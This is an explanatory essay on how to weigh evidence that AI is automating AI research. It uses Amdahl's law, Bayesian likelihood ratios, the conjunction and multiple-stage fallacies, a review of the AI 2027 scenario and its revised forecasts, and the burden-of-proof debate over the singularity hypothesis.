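# Evidence standards for judging scenarios in which AI automates its own research and development

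## What does it mean for AI to automate AI research?

Research automation is the use of AI systems to do work that goes into building better AI systems. AI companies have done a little of this for years and a great deal since 2025. Some researchers expect it to speed up AI progress sharply, since a better AI system is also a better AI researcher and can help produce the next system sooner. Others expect the gains to level off as the easy discoveries run out, or as the work reaches steps that AI cannot speed up. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two dangers of a sharp speedup. People would understand and control less of how AI systems are built, and they would have less time to deal with what those systems can do.

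In the mid-1960s I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, argued that a machine smarter than any person could design even better machines, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. OpenAI now aims to build part of what Good described, an automated AI researcher, by March 2028. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company already has an automated "research intern", its goal for September 2026. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic write in *When AI builds itself* that a system able to develop its own successor is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

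### The work and who does it

Toner and colleagues define AI research and development as the scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. Most of this work follows a repeating cycle. For example, a researcher might hypothesize that a language model would learn mathematics faster if its training data came in a different order. To test this, the researcher designs an experiment, such as training two small models that differ only in the order of their data, and decides how big a difference would count. The next steps are to write the code, start the runs on a cluster of processors, watch for crashes, and judge whether the gap between the two models is real or noise. If it looks real, the idea can be dropped, tested at a larger scale, or used in the training run of the company's next model. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D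 triggers an intelligence explosion?* that such a training run can take three months or more.

Companies tend to divide this work between research scientists, who come up with hypotheses, design experiments and interpret unexpected results, and research engineers, who write the code, fix bugs and keep the runs going. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers, who all expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, and to leave hypotheses and the analysis of results to people. AI did take over the engineers' work first, but sooner than most of them expected. Only two thought that within five years agents (AI models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a computer) would carry out experiments from a plain-language description. By June 2026, less than two years later,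 Anthropic reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment.

In late 2026, AI agents at the leading companies write most of the new code, repair research infrastructure and run a good part of the experiments, but they decide little about what to research. OpenAI's "intern" handles well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, which divides research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating the results. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the output. The *Technical primer* published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November describes a similar division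 of labour across the industry, in which AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

### A ladder of claims

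"AI is automating AI research" can mean at least six different things. In rough order of how much they ask of the world:

1. Researchers use AI in their work.
2. AI does whole tasks, from the assignment to the finished result.
3. AI raises researchers' output. The name for this is uplift: how much more a person or team produces with AI than they would without it.
4. AI progress speeds up. This is acceleration, a rise in the rate of progress itself, as distinct from a rise in the amount of work that AI does.
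5. Humans are no longer needed. At this point, full automation, AI systems can do all the work of AI research and development without human help.
6. Progress explodes. In an intelligence explosion, AI-driven acceleration compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

Evidence for one of these claims is not yet evidence for the next, and the gap between one claim and the next can be large. Anthropic is an example. According to Inc. Russia's summary of a letter from AISI's leadership to the British prime minister, AI had a substantial part in more than 90% of the company's research work, Claude did the main part of the work under human supervision in 26% of research tasks in August 2026, and the company had recorded no fully autonomous development of a new model.

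A finished task also doesn't always mean more output. Checking and correcting an agent takes time, and Toner and colleagues point to a study in which AI tools slowed software developers down in some cases. Agents also do some work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic, a job that the engineer in charge estimated would take a human four years. Those four years shouldn't be counted as time saved, because no one was going to spend them on the job. The fixes were still valuable, as the errors fell by a factor of a thousand, but the four-year estimate doesn't measure that value.

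AI can also speed up research without fully automating it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and concluded in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before. Human researchers remained in control, and most of the speed-up came from their use of AI as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. In theory, an AI system could also meet the definition of full automation without speeding up research, if it could do every research task but was slow and expensive.

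Even fast and full automation of AI research would not guarantee an intelligence explosion. The difficulty of making discoveries may grow faster than the automated workforce, in which case progress would slow even without humans limiting it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but think it less clear how much this will accelerate AI capabilities.

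The phrase "recursive self-improvement" tends to blur these distinctions because people use it in different senses. Broadly, it means a loop in which an AI system's improvements make it, or its successor, better at producing further improvements, even if people are still involved. Anthropic and AISI reserve the phrase for the case in which no human takes part, while Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* reports that other companies apply it to any feedback from AI into model development. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, proposes the terms "weak recursion" and "strong recursion". Weak recursion, which is common in history, occurs when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself, as when iron tools helped smiths make more iron and railways carried the material for more railways.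 Strong recursion, in which a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself, has never happened as far as anyone knows. Ball takes METR's study as good evidence of weak recursion but almost no evidence of strong recursion, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and he suspects that human researchers very often did the specifying.

### Amdahl's law

Between higher output and faster progress stands a piece of arithmetic from computer engineering. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest does not change, the whole becomes

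1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. Take the project on the order of training data and suppose that it lasts 100 days, 50 of them for writing and debugging code and 50 for everything else. An agent makes the coding ten times faster, so it now takes 5 days. The project takes 55 days instead of 100, and the whole has become about 1.8 times faster: 1 / (0.5 + 0.05). A perfect coding agent that needed no time at all would bring the total down to 50 days and the speed-up to 2. No further improvement in coding can push it past that.

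| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Whole project, if that share becomes 10 times faster | Whole project, if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2 times faster |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The part that AI does not speed up is the bottleneck. In the example, it took 50 of the project's 100 days before automation and takes 50 of 55 days, or 91%, afterwards. OpenAI likewise expects the least automatable tasks to take a growing share of its researchers' effort, and warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with its figures for code and experiments. The slow part can also take longer than it did before. At Anthropic, human code review became a new bottleneck once agents were producing much more code. If the extra code added 10 days of review to the 100-day project, the speed-up would drop from 1.8 to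 about 1.5.

The formula is only a rough guide, though, because it assumes a fixed mix of work, and researchers change what they do as their tools improve. When code becomes easier to produce, they may run twenty rough experiments where they used to think hard about one, and they may gain more from this than the formula allows. The result also depends heavily on how large the slow part is, which is disputed. Favaro and Clark suppose that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If it is 5%, automating the rest could speed up research by as much as twenty times, even if AI never learns to choose a good problem. Owen's interviewees also thought that high-level planning took relatively little time, though they called it crucial.

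The formula should use the share of calendar time between an idea and its result, rather than the share of human labour hours. A three-month training run takes three months whoever wrote the code, and an experiment waiting for processors waits just as long. Nobody outside the companies can measure this share of calendar time well. The formula also doesn't account for how long a bottleneck lasts. If AI is about to learn the slow half of the work as well, the 1.8 figure applies only to this year.

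### What an observation is worth

Since one piece of evidence can be strong for one claim on the ladder and weak for another, it helps to have a measure of strength. The likelihood ratio is such a measure: how probable an observation is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief, then takes a simple form with odds. (A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4.)

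odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Someone wakes up and wonders whether it rained in the night. At this time of year it rains one night in five, so the odds of rain are 1 to 4. The street outside is wet. It is wet after nine rainy nights in ten, but also after three dry nights in ten, because a cleaning truck sometimes passes. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, which raises the odds to 3 to 4 and the probability of rain from 20% to about 43%. If this person had seen wet roofs on the parked cars instead, the evidence would have been stronger. The roofs are also wet after nine rainy nights in ten, but the truck does not reach them, and they are wet after only three dry nights in a hundred. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.9 / 0.03 = 30, the odds 30 to 4, and the probability of rain about 88%. Wet roofs are better evidence than a wet street because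 little other than rain wets them.

A company's announcement that AI writes most of its code is strong evidence that AI does whole coding tasks, since it would be hard to explain otherwise. It is very weak evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow within a few years, because people who expect progress to level off also expect AI to write plenty of code before it does. Suppose, for illustration, that the announcement had a probability of 95% if an explosion is coming and 80% if it is not. The ratio is about 1.2, so a reader who gave the explosion a 10% chance beforehand should now give it about 12%.

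Motive and repetition can further reduce the value of such an announcement as evidence. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology quoted in Scientific American, wrote that the big AI companies are "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". To the extent that he is right, companies would make impressive announcements whether or not the claim was true, which moves the likelihood ratio towards 1. Repeated announcements add little if they rest on similar evidence. Multiplying the ratios of ten announcements is valid only if the announcements are independent of each other given whether the claim is true. If they were, even a ratio of 1.2 for each would turn odds of 1 to 9 into odds of about 6 to 9. But ten companies that have similar coding agents and report similar shares of AI-written code are mostly providing the same evidence.

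### Two camps

Among the participants with strong views at the Georgetown workshop, one group expected rapid progress to very advanced systems, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier.

Chan and colleagues represent the rapid-acceleration camp. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They expect AI to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. They argue that AI systems doing research would produce better and cheaper AI systems, which would in effect add more researchers. If expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's models, they calculate, a single leading developer already has enough computing power for the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ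 thousands. They judge that this feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and steps that take time, but they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, but that result doesn't show how likely any of them thought it was.

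In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, by contrast, the writer Ramez Naam doubts that AI self-improvement would run away, because each further gain requires more research than the one before. Naam accepts that AI helps to improve AI and expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive at some point. Naam's position is milder than that of some workshop participants, who expected AI to stall short of human performance in at least some key areas. Naam expects progress that is very fast by the standards of nearly any other technology. Neither Naam nor Chan and colleagues think that the self-improvement loop sustains itself today. Chan and colleagues believe that the newest systems are probably getting close to that point, while Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to reach it.

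## How likely is a scenario that is detailed and plausible?

Many people first encountered the view that AI progress will accelerate sharply as a story. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its coding, then its research, and reaches superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, in the course of 2027. This story must be less likely than the bare claim that AI will one day automate AI research, because that could also happen with different dates, rivals and methods. The conjunction rule in probability states that the probability of A and B both happening is never higher than the probability of A alone. The story nevertheless feels more likely than the bare claim because a reader can follow how each event leads to the next.

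### Why detail convinces

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people follow this rule. They told 142 students about Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, and as a student had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most of the students (85%) chose the second option, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Linda resembles a feminist much more than a bank teller, and the students seem to have judged resemblance instead of probability.

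The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. To check, the two psychologists gave another 75 students the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Training helped only partly. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake, and practising doctors made it in 91% of cases on average when ranking a patient's possible symptoms.

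In the experiments closest to AI scenarios, Tversky and Kahneman asked participants for forecasts about 1983. Some estimated the probability of an outcome, and others estimated the probability of the same outcome together with a possible cause. One experiment, about a flood, had 245 student participants. The other two had 115 participants, mostly professional analysts at a forecasting congress, and many of them had used scenarios in their work.

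| Outcome | Average estimate for the outcome alone | Added cause | Average estimate for cause and outcome together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |

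The professionals rated the diplomatic break more than three times as probable when it came with an invasion. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one version, so they can't have read the shorter one as "a break without an invasion". Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than how likely both are together, and that the higher probability then raises their estimate. A reader of a scenario faces the same problem throughout. Given that OpenBrain has automated its coding, faster research seems natural, and the reader easily forgets to allow for the chance that the coding is never automated.

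Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that they designed these problems to elicit the mistake, so the results don't show how often people make it in ordinary life. They also found that asking for counts instead of percentages made the mistake less common. When they asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of students gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many men out of 100, 25% did, and when students also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55, 11% did. Counting cases makes it easier to see that the second group is part of the first.

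The same can be done with a scenario, by splitting it into steps and giving each a number. A short version of the story about automated research might go like this:

1. AI agents take over nearly all coding at a leading company.
2. Research at the company becomes much faster as a result.
3. The faster research produces an AI system as good as the best human researchers.
4. The company runs very large numbers of these systems on its own research.
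5. Their discoveries come faster than new ones get harder to make, and years of progress fit into months.

If a scenario has five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 90% per step, it is about 59%. With ten steps at 90%, it is only about 35%, and *AI 2027* makes far more than ten claims. Someone who gives each step 80% probably still feels that the whole scenario is likely.

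### The multiple-stage fallacy

Splitting a story into steps can also make its probability look much too low. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and therefore about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. On Silver's figures the chance of passing the last two was 25%, but prediction markets put it at 75%, and Trump did win the nomination. Arbital's wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy* places Silver's error in the later stages, not in giving Trump a low chance in advance. If Trump passed the first four stages, Silver's picture of the race was wrong, and Trump's chance of passing the fifth was higher than 50%.

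The correct formula multiplies conditional probabilities, each of which assumes that all the earlier steps have happened:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

These can be much higher than the probabilities of the same steps taken alone. Suppose that all five steps of the story above depend on one unknown, which is how readily AI systems learn open-ended research, where the researcher must choose the hypotheses and decide what counts as evidence. There is a two-thirds chance that they learn it readily, in which case each step has a 95% chance. Otherwise each has 50%. Any single step still has an 80% chance, because 2/3 × 95% + 1/3 × 50% = 80%. But the chance of all five is now

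2/3 × 0.95⁵ + 1/3 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.53

| Step | Chance if the steps are independent | Chance given that all earlier steps happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 86% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 92% |
| 5 | 80% | 93% |
| All five | 33% | 53% |

Each success is evidence that AI systems learn research readily, which makes the next success more likely. People who only imagine the earlier successes rarely raise their estimates of the next one by that much.

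The 53% also covers only this one path. In the other 47% of cases, at least one step fails, but an intelligence explosion could still happen another way. For example, coding agents might help a small group of scientists find a different kind of AI, even if today's language models never become good researchers. If there is a 15% chance of an explosion by another route when the first path fails, the total is 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.15, or about 60%. That is nearly double the original 33%, though each step still has an 80% chance. The inputs here are invented. Dependence between steps can also lower the estimate. If companies automate coding by training models very narrowly on it, success at the first step might make the third less likely.

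Arbital gives two more reasons why such products come out low. People tend to choose middling numbers for each step, and a motivated sceptic can always add another step. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, in which someone makes an outcome look likely by listing many routes to it and slightly overrating each one. With ten independent routes, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65% if each has a 10% chance, but 40% if each has a 5% chance.

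The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Arbital quotes, recommends never estimating probabilities by stages, but that goes too far. The formula is a theorem, and a reader who gives up on it is left with an overall impression of the story, which a well-chosen detail can distort. It seems better to use few steps, to imagine that each earlier step has really happened, and to give a separate estimate for reaching the outcome by any route.

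### What a scenario is good for

Even an improbable scenario can be useful. Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but that they were highly misleading as the main way to judge probability. If someone argues that there is no way to get from coding agents to an intelligence explosion, one coherent path without an obvious gap is a good answer, but it doesn't show how likely an intelligence explosion is.

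Writing a scenario also forces its authors to be specific. A month-by-month account needs a figure for how much automated coding speeds up research, which critics can dispute, whereas a vague claim that AI will "transform research" is compatible with almost any outcome. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, says that vaguer statements are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are worth working out even when a particular one is unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman similarly argued that an inflation forecast of 6% to 9% can be more valuable than one of 3% to 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right.

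Planners can use a scenario without settling how likely it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, compares scenarios to the contingencies that defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on the odds. It recommends tying plans to observable triggers, such as AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. This trigger needs a sharper definition, because by the summer of 2026 Anthropic was far past it if AI only has to play a substantial part in the work, but well short of it if AI has to do the main part.

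Scenarios are also biased towards plans that succeed step by step, because these make good stories, and this bias is harder to correct. Failure can come in many ways, each unlikely on its own. AI progress could level off because of a shortage of chips, a lack of good training data, stricter laws, a financial crisis, or some kind of research that models never learn. None of these makes as gripping a story as *AI 2027*, but together they may be more probable. A reader who has seen one vivid scenario of acceleration and none of levelling off has learned little about which is more likely.

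### The chain in *AI 2027* and its critics

The central argument of *AI 2027* has fewer steps than the story around it. First, companies build a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do all the coding work of a leading AI company, in March 2027. According to forecasts published with the scenario, such systems would make AI research about five times faster. Without AI help, human scientists would need about five more years to reach the next milestone, a superhuman AI researcher. At five times the speed, this takes about one year, and less as the speed-up grows. Research then runs about 25 times faster, and superintelligence follows within months.

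The scenario's timing depends heavily on two numbers that nobody has measured, which are how much automated coding speeds up research and how long the remaining work would take humans. If automated coding makes research only three times faster, and the remaining work would take humans ten years, the middle step alone takes more than three years and the events the scenario places in 2027 stretch into the 2030s. The dates could slip this far without any part of the story looking less plausible.

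Some critics rejected the scenario as a whole. According to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of Guardian reporting, the neuroscientist Gary Marcus called it a work of fiction, and Malcolm Murray, an AI risk management expert, argued that real-world inertia would delay complete societal change. Of the two, only Murray identified a faulty step, and his objection bears more on how society changes than on what happens inside one company's research department. The forecasters also disagreed with one another. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the scenario's timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the others did.

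The most damaging criticism concerns the forecasting model used to estimate when coding will be automated. It extrapolates the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, now concedes that this method has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would. Experts also disagree about whether each doubling of the time horizon should take less time than the one before.

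The shape of the curve greatly affects the forecast. Suppose that automated coding is ten doublings of the time horizon away and the next doubling takes 5 months. If every doubling takes 5 months, automated coding arrives in 50 months. If each takes 10% less time than the last, it arrives in about 33. Now suppose that it is twenty doublings away, so that the required tasks are about a thousand times longer than in the first case. Automation then takes 100 months on the steady curve but only about 44 on the accelerating one. The accelerating curve reaches any time horizon within 50 months, because the shrinking doubling times add up to a finite total. A forecaster who assumes such a curve will therefore predict early automation almost regardless of how hard it is to achieve.

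### Changing dates

Kokotajlo and colleagues never treated 2027 as certain. They later added a note that it had been their most likely single year, and that their medians (the dates by which they thought the event had a 50% chance of having happened) were somewhat later. The model's median for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland's own was 2030 because he had added time for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

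The forecasts moved later over 2025. By January 2026 the group expected autonomous AI coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in about 2034, according to Antena 3. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", a system that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. This was partly because of new data on time horizons. But Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon required for automated coding from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At his assumed doubling time of four months, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

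In August the group added two other methods, one based on company revenue and one on uplift in coding. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 (programmers work twice as fast with AI), the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028. It would take 13 months if current uplift were 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, and 33 months if it were 1.2, the upper end of a METR measurement that METR considers too low.

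All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident as a result. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if independent groups had made the estimates, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. They also say Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before setting the inputs for the full one.

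The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows progress. Until then even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They had adopted METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. This would put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. But METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and a figure near the bottom of that range would probably put the scenario ahead of reality again. Lifland and colleagues wrote the update quickly and warn of possible modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion.

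The group was right to revise its forecasts as evidence came in. But when expected dates move by years within a single year, there is little reason to be confident in any one of them, including the latest. The return to 2027 is a new forecast by the same authors and shouldn't count as a success of the old one.

### How the predictions have fared

The scenario's dated predictions are better evidence, because events can contradict them. The AI Futures Project compared the predictions with what had happened by February 2026 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and updated the comparison in August.

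| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI agents sold as personal assistants struggle to find widespread use in 2025, while coding agents begin to transform their field | Largely correct |
| Best score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 74.5%, up from 72% when the scenario came out |
| Leading company has annualised revenue of $18 billion in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
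| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October 2025 |
| Leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | 0 to 2 months among the top US companies |
| China brings its AI projects together and gives priority to acquiring computing power in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| Leading company has annualised revenue of $55 billion in 2026 | Anthropic was at about $68 billion in the third quarter |

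The last figure comes from the $17 billion in quarterly revenue that Fortune reported in November from a securities filing. The group also said in August that its least accurate prediction was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, at least as measured by the survey it had chosen. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) likewise found that consumer agents had disappointed while coding and research agents had improved enormously.

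In February the authors put progress on their quantitative measures at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August at roughly 70% to 90%. These percentages depend on the method of averaging. The February figure averaged over categories of prediction. A plain average of the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, but 7 of them were about computing power. An error in a published graph makes an even bigger difference. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a central run of the original model, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve the authors had published. To their credit, they disclosed all of this, but they were still grading their own work. An independent project, *AI 2027 Tracker*, now gives each prediction a status and lists the evidence for and against it.

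This is a good record for such a specific forecast, but it mostly covers the scenario's early developments in agents, revenue, computing power and coding. Someone who expects progress to level off in 2028 could have predicted most of the same events, so the likelihood ratio barely favours an intelligence explosion over a plateau. The authors calculated in February that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. That calculation extrapolates from the early events to the later ones by assuming that reality is following the scenario, only more slowly.

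### Where a sceptic's confidence drops

*An AI Skeptic's Case for Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reduces the story to four propositions and states a confidence level for each of the first three.

| Proposition | Stated confidence |
|---|---|
| AI can write code well enough for small tasks and short programs | "unassailably true" |
| Some of these programs help machine learning research | "unassailably true" |
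| AI will therefore speed up progress in AI capabilities | "almost certainly true" |
| More capable AI will help more, speeding up progress further, until there is an intelligence explosion | None given |

The writer says short-term recursive self-improvement seems inevitable, but doesn't expect an intelligence explosion in the next few years. The writer loses confidence at the fourth proposition because nobody knows how far or how fast the loop would run. Constant gains in AI have required exponentially growing resources, so self-improvement would have to speed up progress by more than these growing requirements slow it down. AI systems might stay much worse than people at some necessary kinds of work, as they are at driving in snow. Intelligence might have a lower ceiling than people assume, or the current approach to AI might fall far short of general intelligence. The writer admits that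 these doubts could be rationalisations for a conclusion that would be nice to believe.

The essay's steps are also unequal in size. The first two describe things anyone can observe. The third moves from using AI in research to faster progress, and the essay's own footnote mentions a study in which AI slowed developers down by 19% while they believed it had made them 20% faster. METR's estimate supports this step much better than anything available when the essay appeared. The fourth covers the rest of the argument in one sentence: AI learns the rest of research, each gain produces a further gain, and the gains don't shrink too quickly. *AI 2027* divides the same stretch into milestones with dates and multipliers, which makes it easier to examine but adds no observations. Whether progress would compound depends on a rate, and a writer can produce either outcome by choosing a different number.

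The sceptic also describes a second route to an explosion, in which language models are a dead end but still speed up the work of people developing other kinds of AI, such as systems that combine neural networks with symbolic logic. The writer says this possibility was the main reason for writing the essay. It belongs in the estimate for the fourth proposition, which almost entirely determines the probability of the whole argument. If each of the first three propositions has a 99% chance given the ones before it, together they have a 97% chance. A reader who then gives the fourth a 10% chance should put the whole argument at just under 10%, and one who gives it 70% should put the whole argument at about 68%.

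## Who has to prove what, and how much proof does action need?

If one reader gives the sceptic's fourth proposition a 10% chance and another gives it 70%, each could ask the other to justify the number. Critics of the intelligence explosion usually say that the second reader must provide the evidence, because the claim is so large. Even if they are right, a government may have to decide on precautions before that evidence is available, and some precautions make sense at a 10% chance.

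### The case for a heavy burden

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) puts the burden of proof on those who predict an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving AI grows more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He calls this claim extraordinary, meaning it has a low probability before anyone looks at the evidence. He argues that only strong evidence could make it credible, and he finds the existing evidence weak.

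The probability starts low because of the growth the claim requires. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. Most theorists of an intelligence explosion therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last and the curve reaches infinity on a finite date. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Some quantities do grow like this for a while. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model projected an infinite population by 2026. The actual population is a little over 8 billion, and in 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

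Thorstad therefore argues that a spell of fast growth is not enough, and that believers must show why growth would stay fast through many rounds of self-improvement. He sees several reasons why it wouldn't. Ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, and energy, money and the laws of physics set limits. Exponential growth in computing power has also brought at best linear gains on measures such as chess ratings. This last argument depends on the choice of scale, though, because chess ratings are logarithmic. An extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds.

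Thorstad also criticises two well-known arguments for the explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a small difference in design ability can make a huge difference to the result, since Alan Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single data point from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Bostrom listed ways AI could improve quickly, such as larger datasets and faster hardware. Thorstad accepts that these are plausible but says Bostrom reads too much into them, because each could happen without an explosion.

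Since 2024 the evidence has changed more on some of these points than on others. Thorstad wrote before AI agents did much research at the leading companies, and it is now much harder to doubt that AI can contribute to its own improvement. But he granted that AI might approach human intelligence. He objected that the gains would not compound for long, and a company's figures for AI-written code don't refute that.

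### A smaller claim needs less proof

In terms of odds, a heavy burden of proof amounts to a low starting probability. Suppose two people agree that all the evidence so far has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of an explosion. If one started at 1% and the other at 20%, the first is now at about 9% and the second at about 71%. They disagree only about the starting point, and the right starting point depends on exactly what the claim is.

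Thorstad argues against a very strong claim, that machines will end up as far above humans as humans are above mice. Chan and colleagues use a much weaker definition of an intelligence explosion, which requires only years of progress in months or less. If AI companies made five years of progress in six months and then reached a limit, that would meet this definition but fall far short of what Thorstad describes.

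The main reply to Thorstad, *Rebooting the Singularity* by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, uses this gap to separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, with much better arguments for it and much less compelling objections. They also defend the strong version with evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model. The abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, concedes more to the critics. It describes the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but says self-improvement could credibly bring changes that matter for safety within a short time.

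One reader of *Rebooting the Singularity* objected to its assumption that twice the computing power gives twice the researchers. The reader argued that copies of one AI system share the same blind spots, so a company staffed by them would be a "groupthink factory". Kirk-Giannini answered that copies could retrain and develop new ideas, and that a company hiring more and more humans has to settle for weaker candidates. Neither had data on large numbers of copies working together.

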